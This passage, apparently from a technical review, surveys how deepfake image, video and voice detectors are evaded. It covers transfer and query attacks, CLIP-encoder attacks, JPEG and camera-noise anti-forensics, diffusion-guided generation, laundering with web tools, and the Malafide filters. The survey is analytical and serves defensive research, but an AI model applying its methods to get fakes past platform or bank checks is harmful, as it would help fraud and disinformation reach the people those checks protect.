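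An attacker who chooses the right surrogate and attack for each image can do much better than these averages. Mamede and colleagues also counted an image as a success if any combination of available surrogate and attack produced a version that fooled the target. With all 59 other detectors available, this raised the success rate to 96.37%. The rate was still 64.48% when they excluded every surrogate that had the target's network design or had been trained on all of the target's deepfake data.

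The team presents that last figure as an upper bound, because an attacker who can't query the target has no way to find out which candidate works. The detectors were also mediocre, with an average AUC of 0.75 on a mix of manipulations, and a fake that only just exceeds the threshold is easy to push below it.

### Why the published figures disagree

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, attacked five deepfake detectors at 9/255. When surrogate and target differed, PGD, the standard iterative attack, succeeded on 89.8% of images. The one-step gradient attack succeeded on 56.5%, and an attack designed to work on spatial frequencies as well as pixels succeeded on 59.9%.

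Korgialas, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR++*, found far less transfer. They prepared attacks on three convolutional surrogates and tried them on a transformer. Standard gradient attacks fooled at least one surrogate on 91% to 100% of the images, but the transformer on only about 4% to 20%. Their method, in which language models select and mix several kinds of attack for each image, fooled the transformer on 44.3%, though it had the advantage of a perturbation budget that could rise from 8/255 to 16/255.

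| Study | Surrogates | Budget | What the rate measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eddoubi and colleagues | Six together, target left out | 8/255 | Relative fall in AUC, real photos attacked too | 70.6% |
| Eddoubi and colleagues | Six together, target left out | 16/255 | Relative fall in AUC, real photos attacked too | 81.7% |
| Mamede and colleagues | One, averaged over all choices | 8/255 | Share of previously caught fakes that pass | 7.2% and 19.5% |
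| Mamede and colleagues | Best for each image, close relatives excluded | 8/255 | Share of previously caught fakes that pass | 64.5% |
| Korgialas and colleagues | Three convolutional, transformer target | 8/255 | Share of fakes that pass | about 4–20% |
| Serrano and colleagues | One, same training data as target | 9/255 | Share of attacked images misclassified | 89.8% |

The budget explains only part of the gap between RAID and Mamede. Halving the budget lowers RAID's average from 81.7% to 70.6%, which is still more than three times Mamede's better average at the same budget.

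The definition of success matters more. Suppose an attack fools an otherwise perfect detector on a share p of images, and every fooled fake scores below all the real photos. If the attacker alters only fakes, the AUC falls from 1 to 1 − p. If the attacker also alters real photos, and the fooled ones score above all the fakes, the detector ranks a pair correctly only when neither image fooled it, so the AUC falls to (1 − p)². An attack that fools half the images then counts as a 75% success by RAID's measure.

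This model is crude, but it brings the two studies' results close together. At 8/255, RAID contains 42 results for attacks prepared on one surrogate and tried on a different detector, with an average fall in AUC of 31%. Converting each result with the formula above gives an average of about a fifth of images fooled, close to the 19.5% for CW-EOT. The same formula converts the 70.6% for six surrogates to just under half of images fooled. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing attacks on one arbitrary surrogate with attacks on several together, and most of the rest comes from the teams measuring success differently.

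The 89.8% from Serrano and colleagues is harder to explain. They trained all five detectors on the same dataset, FaceForensics++, with the same benchmark's training recipe, which favours transfer. But Korgialas and colleagues also trained surrogates and targets on the same data and saw little transfer. Serrano and colleagues' figure includes any attacked images that the target would have got wrong anyway, but this probably added little because their detectors made few mistakes on FaceForensics++. Transfer was probably high because the five detectors resemble one another more than the sixty do, though the team did not test this.

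Their "cross-dataset" results need similar care. Only the test images came from a different dataset, Celeb-DF; the surrogate and target models had all been trained on FaceForensics++. On the Celeb-DF images, PGD succeeded 66.7% of the time when transferred to other models. But it succeeded only 65.1% of the time against the model used to prepare the attack, where it should work almost every time, so something other than poor transfer must have limited it.

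### Learning from the target's answers

Query attacks come in two kinds, depending on what the target reveals. If it returns a score, the attacker can estimate the missing gradient. Submitting two copies of an image, one shifted slightly along a direction u and the other shifted the opposite way, gives the slope in that direction:

$$\frac{f(x+hu)-f(x-hu)}{2h}.$$

Here h is the size of the shift. Measuring the slope separately for each of 150,528 colour values would take about 300,000 queries, so practical attacks change many pixels together and keep the changes that lower the score. If the target returns only "real" or "fake", the attacker can start from an image that already passes as real and move it gradually towards the fake, checking at each step that it still passes.

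Korgialas and colleagues say that an attack usually takes hundreds to thousands of queries per image. A commercial detection service that returns a score for each picture provides the feedback such an attack needs, for a fee. A social network reveals much less. It may accept a photo and delete the account a week later, and it can notice someone uploading a thousand versions of one portrait. Serrano and colleagues consider attacks with so many queries often infeasible in practice, so they study transfer attacks instead.

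Their experiments, like those behind RAID, therefore do not show how well a full query attack would work against a forensic classifier. The comparison by Korgialas and colleagues includes three query attacks, with success rates below 1%, but the team let them query only the surrogates to keep the target unseen. The low rates show that the resulting images transfer badly, not how well an attacker would do by querying the real target.

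Sometimes a forger needs very few queries. Carlini and Farid point out that the student who invented a congressional candidate did not need a particular face. If a classifier catches 90% of fakes, a forger who keeps uploading new portraits will need ten attempts on average to get one through. LinkedIn's classifier caught 98% of fakes from familiar generators, which would raise the average to 50. The forger needs no gradients, surrogate model or altered pixels, and the method fails only if the platform limits attempts or the forger needs a specific picture.

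Mamede's 64.48% success rate mixes the two routes. Excluding close relatives leaves 30 or 40 eligible surrogates for each target, so two attacks produce 60 or 80 candidate versions of each fake. An attacker who tried them one after another would need at most that many yes-or-no answers, far fewer than a typical query attack needs. If the tries were independent, even a 5% chance each would give a success rate of about 95% after 60 tries. The actual rate is much lower, so the failures must cluster on some fakes that the target catches whichever surrogate the attacker uses.

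### When the detector's main part is public

An attacker can sometimes use part of the detector itself as the surrogate. Many developers, including LinkedIn's team, build a detector by adding a few layers of their own to a network that is already trained. The usual choice is CLIP, whose image encoder is public. An attacker can download the encoder and change a fake picture until the encoder's output, a list of numbers, resembles that of an authentic photo, without knowing anything about the private layers.

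Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Anti-forensics Attack against Image Forgery Detection via Multi-modal Guidance*, did this with an attack they call ForgeryEraser. CLIP also has a text encoder, which places descriptions in the same space as pictures. The team encoded one set of phrases that describe authentic photos, A_real, and another that describes typical flaws of fakes, A_fake. The attack then moves the picture towards the former and away from the latter:

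$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{a \in A_{\text{real}}}\big(1-\cos(E(x+\delta),a)\big) + \sum_{a \in A_{\text{fake}}}\cos(E(x+\delta),a).$$

The cosine measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Nothing in this formula refers to the detector under attack.

The team tested six detectors built on CLIP or a variant of it. Before the attack, they caught between 62.5% and 99.5% of fakes, depending on the detector and test set. At an attack strength of 8/255 they caught between 0.5% and 37.6%, and at 4/255 between 4.8% and 55.6%. Real photos altered in the same way passed as real at least 95% of the time. For a detector called Effort, the share of real photos judged correctly rose from 67.2% to 95.5%. The attack evidently makes almost any picture look authentic to these detectors.

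The attack needed text to guide its changes. When the team pushed the numbers away from their starting point without this guidance, Effort caught 91.4% of the fakes, compared with 90.8% without any attack. The guided changes survived JPEG compression down to quality 50 on the four detectors for which the team considered that test meaningful.

Two of the six, SIDA and FakeVLM, output a written explanation with their verdict. In the examples that Li and colleagues show, the explanations changed with the verdict. SIDA's output for a generated picture of a clock originally listed physically incorrect reflections, but after the attack it described the light as accurate. These are single examples, but they are a reason not to treat a fluent explanation as an independent check.

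Effort and AIDE are also among the nine outside detectors in the RAID tests, where their performance fell only moderately at twice the budget. Under ForgeryEraser, the share of fakes caught fell from 96.5% to 14.2% for AIDE and from 90.8% to 9.4% for Effort. The two sets of results are not directly comparable because the test images and measures differ. Still, a detector that resists noise prepared on a mixed group of surrogates may offer little resistance to an attack on the exact encoder it contains.

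Detectors that judge an image by how well an autoencoder rebuilds it depend on a public component in the same way. Demchenko and colleagues prepared each attacked image using only an autoencoder, and the same images worked against all three of their detectors. They made attacks using the autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux. Each attack also reduced the accuracy of detectors that used one of the other autoencoders, although it was usually more damaging when the detector used the same one as the attack.

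Midjourney is proprietary, but a defender can recognise its pictures with high confidence using the public autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2. A forger can use the same autoencoder to prepare an attack. Light JPEG compression made the detectors slightly more accurate on attacked images, but stronger compression harmed the detectors more than it weakened the attack.

Demchenko and colleagues caution that images made to fool a reconstruction-based detector may not fool a trained classifier, and they leave finding images that fool both to future work. Until someone finds them, a platform that runs both kinds of detector will be harder to fool than the detectors in any of these experiments.

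## Can forensic traces be removed or imitated without adversarial noise?

Most of the attacks described so far, including ForgeryEraser, add noise that the attacker calculates from a neural network. A forger can also directly remove the forensic traces that reveal a fake, or add the ones a real photo should have. Researchers call this counter-forensics or anti-forensics, and it is older than neural detectors.

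### Hiding a resize and faking a camera

Someone who pastes a face into a photo usually has to scale or rotate it first. The software calculates each new pixel as a weighted average of nearby old ones, and the weights repeat at regular intervals across the picture. An analyst who finds this repetition knows that someone resized that part. Kirchner and Böhme (2007) found a way to resize and rotate images without the pattern, and developed it further in *Hiding Traces of Resampling in Digital Images* (2008). Their method randomly shifts where the software samples the old picture, with smaller shifts near edges so that they don't look ragged. Böhme and Kirchner report in *Counter-Forensics* (2012) that a detector with a 1% false positive rate still caught 10% to 20% of the disguised images.

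They measure the cost in image quality as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR} = -20 \log_{10} r .$$

Here r is the typical (root-mean-square) difference between two images, as a share of the brightness range. It is 1% at 40 dB and about 3% at 30 dB. The disguised version measured 30 to 40 dB when compared with an ordinarily resized image.

JPEG compression leaves a different trace. It turns each 8-by-8 square into 64 frequency values, divides each value y by a step size q, and rounds. After decompression, the value is

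$$\hat{y} = q \cdot \operatorname{round}(y/q),$$

so a histogram of these values has spikes at multiples of q and gaps between them. That matters to someone who wants to pass off an edited picture as a camera's original, uncompressed file. Stamm and Liu (2011), in *Anti-Forensics of Digital Image Compression*, worked on hiding such traces. The method adds random noise that fills the gaps, so that the histogram looks like that of a photo nobody has compressed. In a test on 244 images that Böhme and Kirchner describe, a detector then recognised the earlier compression in only 4% of the lightly compressed images and 18% of the heavily compressed ones. They point out that the test came without a false positive rate, and that the only quality figure, 41.6 dB, is for a single image.

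Analysts can also link a photo to an individual camera, because the cells of a sensor differ slightly in sensitivity and leave a faint, fixed pattern. To make a photo I from camera A appear to come from camera B, a forger takes out one pattern and puts in the other:

$$I' = (I - D_A)\,\frac{F_B}{F_A} + D_B .$$

D is each cell's signal in darkness, and F is its relative sensitivity. After this treatment, 350 photos from a Canon S70 strongly matched the pattern of a Canon S45, as the S45's own photos did. The PSNR was below 30 dB, which overstates the damage because removing a sensor's pattern improves the picture.

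Analysts soon found that these disguises leave their own traces. Li, Luo and Huang (2012) found that the noise used to hide JPEG compression destroys statistical correlations in the image, and *Revealing the Traces of JPEG Compression Anti-Forensics* presents a way to detect the method whatever step sizes the compression used. In response, *JPEG anti-forensics with improved tradeoff between forensic undetectability and image quality* presents a disguise that defeats detectors of both the compression and the earlier disguise. *Revealing Traces of Image Resampling and Resampling Antiforensics* (2017) presents a detector that catches both ordinary and disguised resizing.

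A forger can also make an image look too authentic. Cameras record one colour per sensor cell and fill in the other two from neighbouring cells, which leaves a regular pattern that editing disturbs. In one test, artificially restoring this pattern fooled a detector on all 1,000 images. However, the restored images tended to score as more authentic than untouched photos, which could make an analyst suspicious.

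In *Adversarial multimedia forensics* (2018), Barni, Stamm and Tondi review attempts to analyse this contest with game theory. In 2012, Böhme and Kirchner had found it "somewhat reassuring" that nobody had published an attack on forensic methods that use machine learning.

### Laundering and regeneration

The simplest way to remove a trace is to launder the image with ordinary processing such as resizing, cropping or recompression. This blurs or rounds away fine regularities in the pixels, even if the forger doesn't know what they are. Carlini and Farid write that laundering often lowers a classifier's true positive rate by more than ten percentage points. Laundering also removes some of the image's detail. A heavily compressed file can't pass as a camera original, but it attracts no attention on a social network, where nearly every picture is compressed.

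Feedback from the detector makes laundering far more effective. In *TIGA*, Du, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested an attack called R²BA, which adjusts blur, compression, noise and lighting according to the detector's score. With up to 1,000 queries per image, it succeeded on an average of 99.6% of images across four detectors. Against three stronger detectors that it had not queried, the altered images did little better than the originals, so the attack seems to have removed only the traces that the queried detector relied on.

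Heavy compression or noise can also make fake images pass as real. Du and colleagues further processed attacked images, including some from a weak pixel attack called SimBA. After light or moderate compression, only 1% to 2% of the SimBA images passed a ResNet-50 detector, so the attack had almost no remaining effect. But 86% passed after extreme compression, and all of them passed after heavy random noise. With the same noise, only 32% passed a Swin transformer. Some detectors evidently classify images as real when they can no longer find signs of forgery, but noise that strong is easy to see.

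Regeneration replaces an image's fine detail instead of damaging it. A diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise in steps, so a forger can add some noise to a finished picture and have the model remove it. The model keeps the broad content but redraws the texture, replacing the old traces. Defenders can use the same process, called purification, to strip out adversarial noise. But the new texture carries the diffusion model's own traces, and the bias-free training method described earlier teaches a detector to flag such reconstructions.

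Attacks therefore tend to combine the diffusion model with a search for changes that fool a surrogate detector. *ISPCloak* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested one such attack, StealthDiffusion, on fakes from eight generators. Its success rate was 86.5% against the detector AIDE, 64.5% against C2P-CLIP, 48.9% against LGrad and 22.5% against SAFE. The altered images had a PSNR of 33.6 dB and took about five seconds each to compute. The test didn't separate the effect of regeneration from that of the search, so it doesn't show how well regeneration alone would work.

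### Steering the generator

A forger who controls the generator can avoid editing a finished picture altogether. StyleGAN, a face generator, takes two inputs. In Carlini and Farid's description, z sets broad attributes such as pose and hair, while w sets small ones such as freckles. They searched for a single w that would make the classifier's score low for any face:

$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[f(g(z, w))\big].$$

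Here g is the generator and f is the "fake" score. After one search, the forger can generate unlimited faces by keeping w and drawing a new z each time. The attack reduced the classifier's AUC from 0.99 to 0.17. The universal patch described earlier is also reusable, but it leaves a visible square, whereas these faces looked as photorealistic as the originals. Carlini and Farid give no numerical measure of quality and do not identify which trace disappeared. The attack requires full access to both the classifier and the generator.

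TIGA needs the target detector's scores but not its parameters. It slightly alters the unfinished image at each of 50 steps of a diffusion model, without changing the model's parameters. Three surrogate detectors provide a direction for each change, and queries to the target refine it. TIGA makes ten pairs of queries per step, or 1,000 queries per image. It also damps high frequencies in each change to avoid visible artefacts and to weaken the spectral traces that some detectors use. The remaining diffusion steps smooth the change into the image.

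TIGA succeeded on every image against four detectors that were each more than 95% accurate before the attack. Without queries, using only the direction from the surrogate models, it still succeeded on 83% of images, but image quality was much worse. On BRISQUE, a quality score that needs no original for comparison and is lower for better images, TIGA averaged 20.2 and R²BA, the best of the other attacks, averaged 24.9. TIGA may change hair colour or skin tone, but this rarely matters to someone who only wants a plausible face.

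Results on detectors the attack never queried are more informative. The detector Effort missed 22% of the unaltered faces and 67% to 86% of TIGA's in the published settings. PGC, the strictest detector, missed 4% and 22% to 49%, respectively. TIGA's images also survived moderate compression and resizing better than R²BA's. All these tests used faces from a single generator.

### Imitating a camera's noise

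ISPCloak adds a trace that generated pictures lack. Light reaches a sensor as separate photons, so the count in each cell fluctuates, and bright cells fluctuate more. The electronics add noise that doesn't depend on brightness. For a raw signal r, the variance of the noise is therefore

$$\sigma^2(r) = a\,r + b .$$

The camera's software then fills in missing colours and corrects the tones, which spreads the noise across neighbouring pixels and colour channels. Zhao and colleagues argue that generators never learn this process, and that their pictures have roughly constant noise instead.

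The attack first removes some of the generator's fine texture with a denoising network. A second network then estimates the raw sensor data that would have produced the picture. The attack adds noise to this data according to the formula, and the second network turns the result back into an ordinary image. No step uses a detector, and 1,000 images take 32 seconds. On fakes from eight generators, the average success rates were 86.6% against AIDE, 81.5% against SAFE, 81.2% against C2P-CLIP and 59.1% against LGrad. The PSNR was 35.6 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of about four brightness levels out of 255. This was better than the PSNR of the four other attacks compared.

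Zhao and colleagues' explanation is less convincing than their results. When they added only the brightness-dependent noise, 46% of fakes passed SAFE. With only the constant noise, 81% passed, almost as many as with both, although the two versions changed the pictures by about the same amount. The brightness-dependent noise, which the paper treats as the signature of a real sensor, thus contributed very little. After the denoising step alone, which barely alters the picture, 38% passed. The paper gives no figure for untouched fakes, so many of those may be fakes that SAFE would have missed anyway.

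ISPCloak's noise is also newly randomized for each image. It can make a picture look as if it came from a camera, but it doesn't reproduce any particular camera's fixed pattern.

### Recipes from the web

All these methods took specialist knowledge to develop. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WildFakeToolBench*, asked what someone without that knowledge could do with a search engine and a language model. They collected 220 web pages, including Reddit threads, photography blogs and sites that sell image tools. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, picked out the methods these pages describe and wrote a program for each without using any detector. After duplicates were removed, 169 methods remained, and 156 of them (92%) became working tools that run on an ordinary processor. One imitates the effect of printing and scanning a picture.

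The team tried each tool on 105 pictures from five generators, at five settings chosen by the language model. A tool succeeded on a picture if at least one of the five versions passed as real and still resembled the original, with an SSIM of at least 0.75. This threshold is lenient, well below the average SSIM of RAID's attacked images at 8/255. Four of the six detectors use models that process both images and text, and the other two, Community Forensics and AIDE, are conventional classifiers.

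| Detector | Fakes caught before processing (of 105) | Average tool's success | Best tool's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FakeVLM | 101 | 3.2% | 45.5% |
| SIDA-13B | 99 | 4.8% | 25.3% |
| FakeShield | 64 | 11.6% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 72 | 21.9% | 66.7% |
| Community Forensics | 48 | 21.8% | 95.8% |
| AIDE | 85 | 23.1% | 100% |

The success rates count only fakes that the detector caught before processing. Community Forensics had already missed more than half.

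For every detector, the best of 156 web tools beat the best of six image-processing methods from the research literature. However, the larger group had many more chances to produce the top result. If the two groups were equally good, about one web tool in seven, or 22, should beat all six research methods. The actual number ranged from 3 to 25 and was below 22 for four of the six detectors. As a group, the web tools were therefore no better than the research methods.

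Novices no longer need programming skill, but they still lack the knowledge of which tool works. A tool picked at random usually fails, and the best one differs from detector to detector. Feedback from the detector can make up for this. Li, Jiang and colleagues took eight of the most successful tools and tried every combination of them, producing up to 1,275 versions of each picture. On every detector, over 80% of the pictures had at least one version that evaded detection, and on FakeVLM all of them did. This is a best case for the attacker, because the team chose the eight tools by their results on the same pictures. Adding more tools did not always help, since a chain of four worked best against FakeVLM and longer chains did worse.

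### How many tries does a forger need?

Carlini and Farid argue that studies of small perturbations understate the threat. Such studies require the attacker to keep a given picture almost unchanged, while a real forger usually needs only to get some acceptable picture past the detector. The faces from StyleGAN and TIGA have no original to resemble, so a perturbation budget doesn't apply to them. A forger may not need an attack at all. If a classifier catches 90% of fakes, a forger who keeps uploading fresh portraits will get one through after ten uploads on average. That average is 1/(1 − p), where p is the catch rate, assuming that each fake is caught independently of the others. On the same assumption, half of all forgers would succeed within seven uploads, while one in ten would still have failed after 22.

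Independence is a fair assumption for fresh, random pictures from one generator, but p must then be the catch rate for that generator and detector. Du and colleagues ran the same kind of unaltered faces through five detectors, which missed 4%, 21%, 22%, 78% and 91% of them. A forger would need 23 uploads on average against the strictest detector and about one against the weakest. The mean of the five upload counts is 7, but averaging the miss rates first gives 43%, which implies only 2.3 uploads. Using one overall catch rate makes the forger's task look easier than it is. However, a forger who keeps failing can switch to a generator whose pictures the classifier rarely catches, such as Midjourney in the case of LinkedIn's classifier.

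A forger's attempts to disguise the same picture are not independent. Eight tools can be combined in 255 ways, but up to a fifth of the pictures failed to get past SIDA-13B in any version. If each combination had an independent 5% chance, almost every picture would have got through. Results also clustered by picture in Mamede's transfer attacks. Unless the forger needs that exact picture, starting again with a new one is therefore a better strategy than reworking one that keeps failing.

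The usual reply is that removing one trace leaves another, as it did with JPEG compression. Du and colleagues found a clear modern example. Pixel noise from PGD fooled a DeiT detector on 85% of images. A second detector, Effort, missed 22% of the unaltered faces but caught every image with the noise, so the attack would have helped a platform that ran both detectors.

TIGA and ISPCloak weaken this reply, because each raised the miss rates of several dissimilar detectors. But Zhao and colleagues tested their four detectors separately, so the success rates they report would allow between 8% and 59% of fakes to pass all four, or 34% if the detectors failed independently. Running four detectors can also cause up to four times as many false alarms on real photos, which is a serious problem for a platform where few uploads are fake.

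Carlini and Farid note that a fact-checker who returns to an old news photo can use detectors built after the forger finished, whereas a social media post has most of its effect within hours.

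## Do the attacks carry over to video and audio?

Most deepfake video detectors find the face in each frame, crop and resize it, and score each crop separately with an image classifier. They then combine the scores into one verdict. The top two entries in Facebook's DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) worked this way. The third-placed team added a classifier for short sequences of frames.

An attacker therefore has to deal with hundreds of frames instead of one, but not every frame has to get past the classifier. A platform can't flag a video because of one suspicious frame, since it would flag too many real videos. Suppose a ten-second clip has about 300 frames, and each passes or fails independently. If an attack got each frame past the classifier 98% of the time, all 300 would pass only 0.2% of the time, so the one-frame rule would catch nearly every fake. But if the classifier wrongly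 flagged 1% of real frames, the rule would also flag 95% of real clips. The platform has to combine the frame scores instead, so the attacker only needs to shift the combined result.

Cropping and compression are harder for an attacker to overcome. A different face detector may crop the face a few pixels further left or resize it differently, which moves the perturbation away from the pixels it was calculated for. Most sites also recompress uploaded videos, which removes fine detail.

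### Attacks on frame-by-frame detectors

Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) gave the first thorough answer in *Exposing Vulnerabilities of Deepfake Detection Systems with Robust Attacks*. Their robust attack uses expectation over transformation, with random shifts, blurring, resizing and noise. The shifts account for differences in cropping. Blurring and resizing served as substitutes for compression, which was not included, because they also remove fine detail.

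They tested the frame classifier XceptionNet on fakes from FaceForensics++, and a sequence detector from the DFDC on fakes from that competition. The sequence detector examines seven frames at a time, spread over 0.4 seconds. The table shows the share of frames or sequences that passed as real, before and after JPEG compression of every frame. In the query attacks, the attacker sees only the detector's scores.

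| Attack | XceptionNet, uncompressed | XceptionNet, compressed | Sequence detector, uncompressed | Sequence detector, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 99.9% | 58.5% | 100% | 77.7% |
| White-box, robust | 99.9% | 98.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Query | 94.7% | 63.7% | 88.0% | 24.4% |
| Query, robust | 96.2% | 83.9% | 88.2% | 51.0% |

Compression stopped many of the simple attacks but almost none of the robust white-box ones. The robust attacks changed the picture more. For XceptionNet, the largest change in brightness averaged about three levels instead of one. The robust attack also survived H.264, the usual format for online video, and 80% of frames still got past XceptionNet at a very strong compression setting. The rates include frames that would have passed without the attack. The sequence detector already missed 8% of fake sequences that had not been attacked, so the 24.4% in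 the table is a modest gain for the attacker.

The query attacks look impractical. They averaged 985 queries per frame, or 2,153 for the robust version, which is roughly 300,000 and 650,000 queries for a ten-second clip. Each query has to return a score for a single frame. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that a service can stop these attacks by limiting queries.

Neekhara, Dolhansky and colleagues, in *Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection*, therefore focused on transfer. They took four classifiers from the DFDC's top three teams, prepared attacks on each, and tested those attacks on the other three. The simple attack succeeded on an average of 38% of videos, and the robust one on 61%. All four classifiers came from the same competition, and Mamede and colleagues found that shared training data helps attacks transfer.

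They also looked for a single perturbation that works on every frame of every video. They calculated it much as Carlini and Farid calculated their universal patch, but the pattern covers the whole face crop, stays within a budget and has to keep working after the random transformations. At a budget of 40/255, it fooled the classifier it was made for on every video and the other three on an average of 68% of videos, but the pattern was fairly visible.

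These transfer figures probably overstate the danger. The tests used uncompressed videos, and half of them were real videos that the attack tried to get flagged as fake, so the rates don't measure evasion alone. The classifiers were also weak before any attack, with an AUC of about 0.72 on the competition's test set.

### Detectors that use motion

Newer detectors look for flaws in how a face changes over time, which an attack on individual frames might leave in place. Gu, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing and Mitigating Temporal Attack in Deepfake Video Detection*, tested nine of them. The attack treats the brightness of each small patch of the face as a signal over 16 consecutive frames. A Fourier transform splits the signal into slow and fast fluctuations, each with an amplitude A (how strong it is) and a phase P (when it peaks). The attack rescales the amplitudes by a mask M and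 leaves the phases alone:

$$\tilde{x} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(M A\, e^{iP}\big).$$

The phases encode most of the timing of blinks and lip movements, so the face still moves naturally. The four fixed versions of this attack are closer to laundering than to a white-box attack because they don't use the detector's gradients or outputs.

On unaltered videos from six test sets, the nine detectors had an average AUC of 0.85. The mildest version of the attack lowered it to 0.69 and the strongest to 0.61. In a separate test, heavy compression alone lowered it to 0.71, so re-encoding a video a few times achieves much of what the attack does. Even under the strongest attack, the detectors scored fake videos above real ones slightly more often than chance, whereas the white-box attacks on image detectors made them usually score real images as more likely to be fake than the actual fakes.

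Gu and colleagues then let the attacker optimise the mask for each video with full access to the detector. Scores for three of the nine detectors fell to between 0.53 and 0.59. The team's own detector, SpInShield, which was trained to ignore amplitudes, scored 0.66, compared with 0.87 to 0.90 against the fixed attacks. The attacker could still change only the amplitudes, so a white-box attack without that limit might lower the scores further.

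### How voice detectors work

A voice detector takes a few seconds of sound and returns a score. RawNet2, one of two standard baselines, works directly on the waveform and takes 64,000 samples as input, which is four seconds at 16,000 samples per second. Twenty fixed filters split the sound into frequency bands, further layers extract features from each short stretch, and a recurrent network condenses these into a single description for scoring. AASIST, the other baseline, starts in a similar way and then compares features across time and frequency.

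Other detectors convert the sound into a spectrogram, an image that shows how much energy each frequency has at each moment, and run an image network such as a ResNet on it. The conversion offers little protection, because an attacker can calculate gradients through it back to the waveform. The best recent systems replace both kinds of input stage with a large network such as wav2vec 2.0, which has already learned general features of speech from huge collections of recordings.

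Researchers usually report the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes the detector misses equals the share of real recordings it wrongly flags. An EER of 50% is no better than guessing. Early transfer tests gave mixed results. In *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Audio DeepFake Detection* (2022), attacks prepared on either LCNN or SpecRNet left the other detector with an EER of 20% or 32%. A third detector, RawNet3, resisted transferred attacks.

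### Adversarial recordings in ASVspoof 5

ASVspoof is a series of public competitions in detecting fake speech, and its fifth edition was the first to include adversarial attacks. In *ASVspoof 5*, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) describe how contributors cloned voices, tested the clones on surrogate detectors, and adjusted their systems based on the results. Seven of the 16 attacks in the final test also used the adversarial filters Malafide, Malacopula or both. Malafide is meant to fool detectors of fake speech, and Malacopula is meant to fool speaker verification, which checks whether a voice belongs to a particular person.

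Malafide doesn't add noise to the recording. It replaces each sample with a weighted sum of nearby ones:

$$x'_n = \sum_k h_k\, x_{n-k}.$$

The attacker optimises the weights h. Applying them changes the sound in the same way an equaliser or the echo of a room does, so the result need not sound like tampering.

The organisers ranked detectors by a cost that penalises rejected real speech about twice as heavily as accepted fakes:

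$$\min_{\tau}\ \big[\,1.90 \times P(\text{real rejected}) + P(\text{fake accepted})\,\big].$$

*Augmentation through Laundering Attacks for Audio Spoof Detection* (2024) describes one entry, an AASIST detector trained partly on laundered speech. Its overall cost was 0.66, compared with 1 for a detector that accepts everything. It was close to useless against the three adversarial attacks it handled worst, with costs between 0.87 and 1.0.

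The attacks had much less effect on stronger detectors. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026), in the competition's results paper, also called *ASVspoof 5*, report that Malafide substantially raised the typical detection cost for detectors trained only on the competition's own data. For detectors built on large pretrained speech networks, the gap between adversarial and ordinary fakes was much smaller. One such entry, *ASASVIcomtech* (2024), had an EER of about 5% on Malacopula attacks. The organisers had fixed the recordings before they scored the final entries, so these results measure transfer and don't show what a white-box attack on the winning system would do.

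Detectors without pretrained networks had the most trouble with MaryTTS, an old system that joins snippets of recorded speech, and those with pretrained networks had the most trouble with YourTTS, an ordinary voice cloner. Neither is an adversarial attack. In October 2026, YourTTS was still the hardest attack for the detector in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026), which had an EER of 7.7% on it, compared with 3.6% overall.

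Unfamiliar recordings caused even more errors. Among the top five entries that could use pretrained networks, four had EERs of 3% to 4% on ASVspoof 5 speech. Their EERs ranged from 7% to 27% on five other collections, without any adversarial filter. A forger may therefore gain more by choosing the right voice generator than by adding a filter. *FoeGlass* (2026) automates the search for text-to-speech output that a detector misses. The samples it found usually fooled other detectors more often than ordinary output from the same generator did.

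### Telephone codecs and loudspeakers

Many telephone codecs keep only frequencies below 4 kHz, so a phone call removes part of any perturbation before the audio reaches a detector, but also part of the evidence that a voice is fake. In the ASVspoof 5 results, these codecs caused more errors than codecs that keep a wider range. Encodec, which rebuilds speech with a neural network, caused even more. Wang, Delgado and colleagues point out that it can leave artefacts in real speech that resemble those of a voice generator.

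Adversarial filters seem to survive at least part of this processing. The organisers compressed some of the test recordings, so each attack's figures cover both clean and compressed speech. Malafide raised the detection cost across that mixture, though most of the extra errors could have come from the clean recordings. Codecs affect the newest detectors less. In the October 2026 test, the EER ranged from 2.9% to 4.5% across codecs and from 0.5% to 7.7% across attacks.

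Playing a fake through a loudspeaker and recording it again is a stronger form of laundering. Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, did this with 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. The EER of their best detector rose from 4.7% to 18.2%. Almost all the errors were fakes that passed as real. After replay, the detector still accepted 98% of real recordings but caught only 59% of the fakes from one generator, XTTS v2, all of which it had caught before.

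Added noise had little effect in a separate test, so poor sound quality alone doesn't explain the drop. The more likely cause is the room, which filters sound with the same kind of weighted sum as Malafide, though no attacker chose the weights. When the team trained the detector on speech filtered to imitate the rooms and equipment, the EER after replay fell to 11%. That result overstates how well the defence works, because the simulated echoes came from the same set-ups as the test recordings.

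Müller and colleagues replayed ordinary fakes and did not test adversarial ones. They note that playing a fake through a loudspeaker and re-recording it can destroy an adversarial perturbation unless the attacker designs it to survive. Replaying a fake may therefore undo an adversarial attack, but the replay alone may be enough to fool the detector.

### Does a second check raise the cost?

A bank that verifies a caller's voice can also test whether the voice is synthetic. An attacker then has to fool both checks with the same sound, and these goals can conflict. *Malacopula* (2024) describes a filter that made three speaker verification systems easier to fool, but a detector of fake speech easily caught the altered recordings. Typical quality ratings also fell from around 3 or 4 to between 1 and 2, so a human listener might notice something wrong.

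ASVspoof 5 measured the benefit of combining speaker verification with fake-speech detection, using an error score that counts rejected customers, accepted strangers and accepted fakes. The organisers' speaker verification system scored 0.69 without a fake-speech detector, and the best combined entry scored 0.08. One attack used the Malafide and Malacopula filters together to fool both the verifier and the detector. It was the hardest adversarial attack for combined systems with pretrained networks, though unfiltered YourTTS speech was harder.

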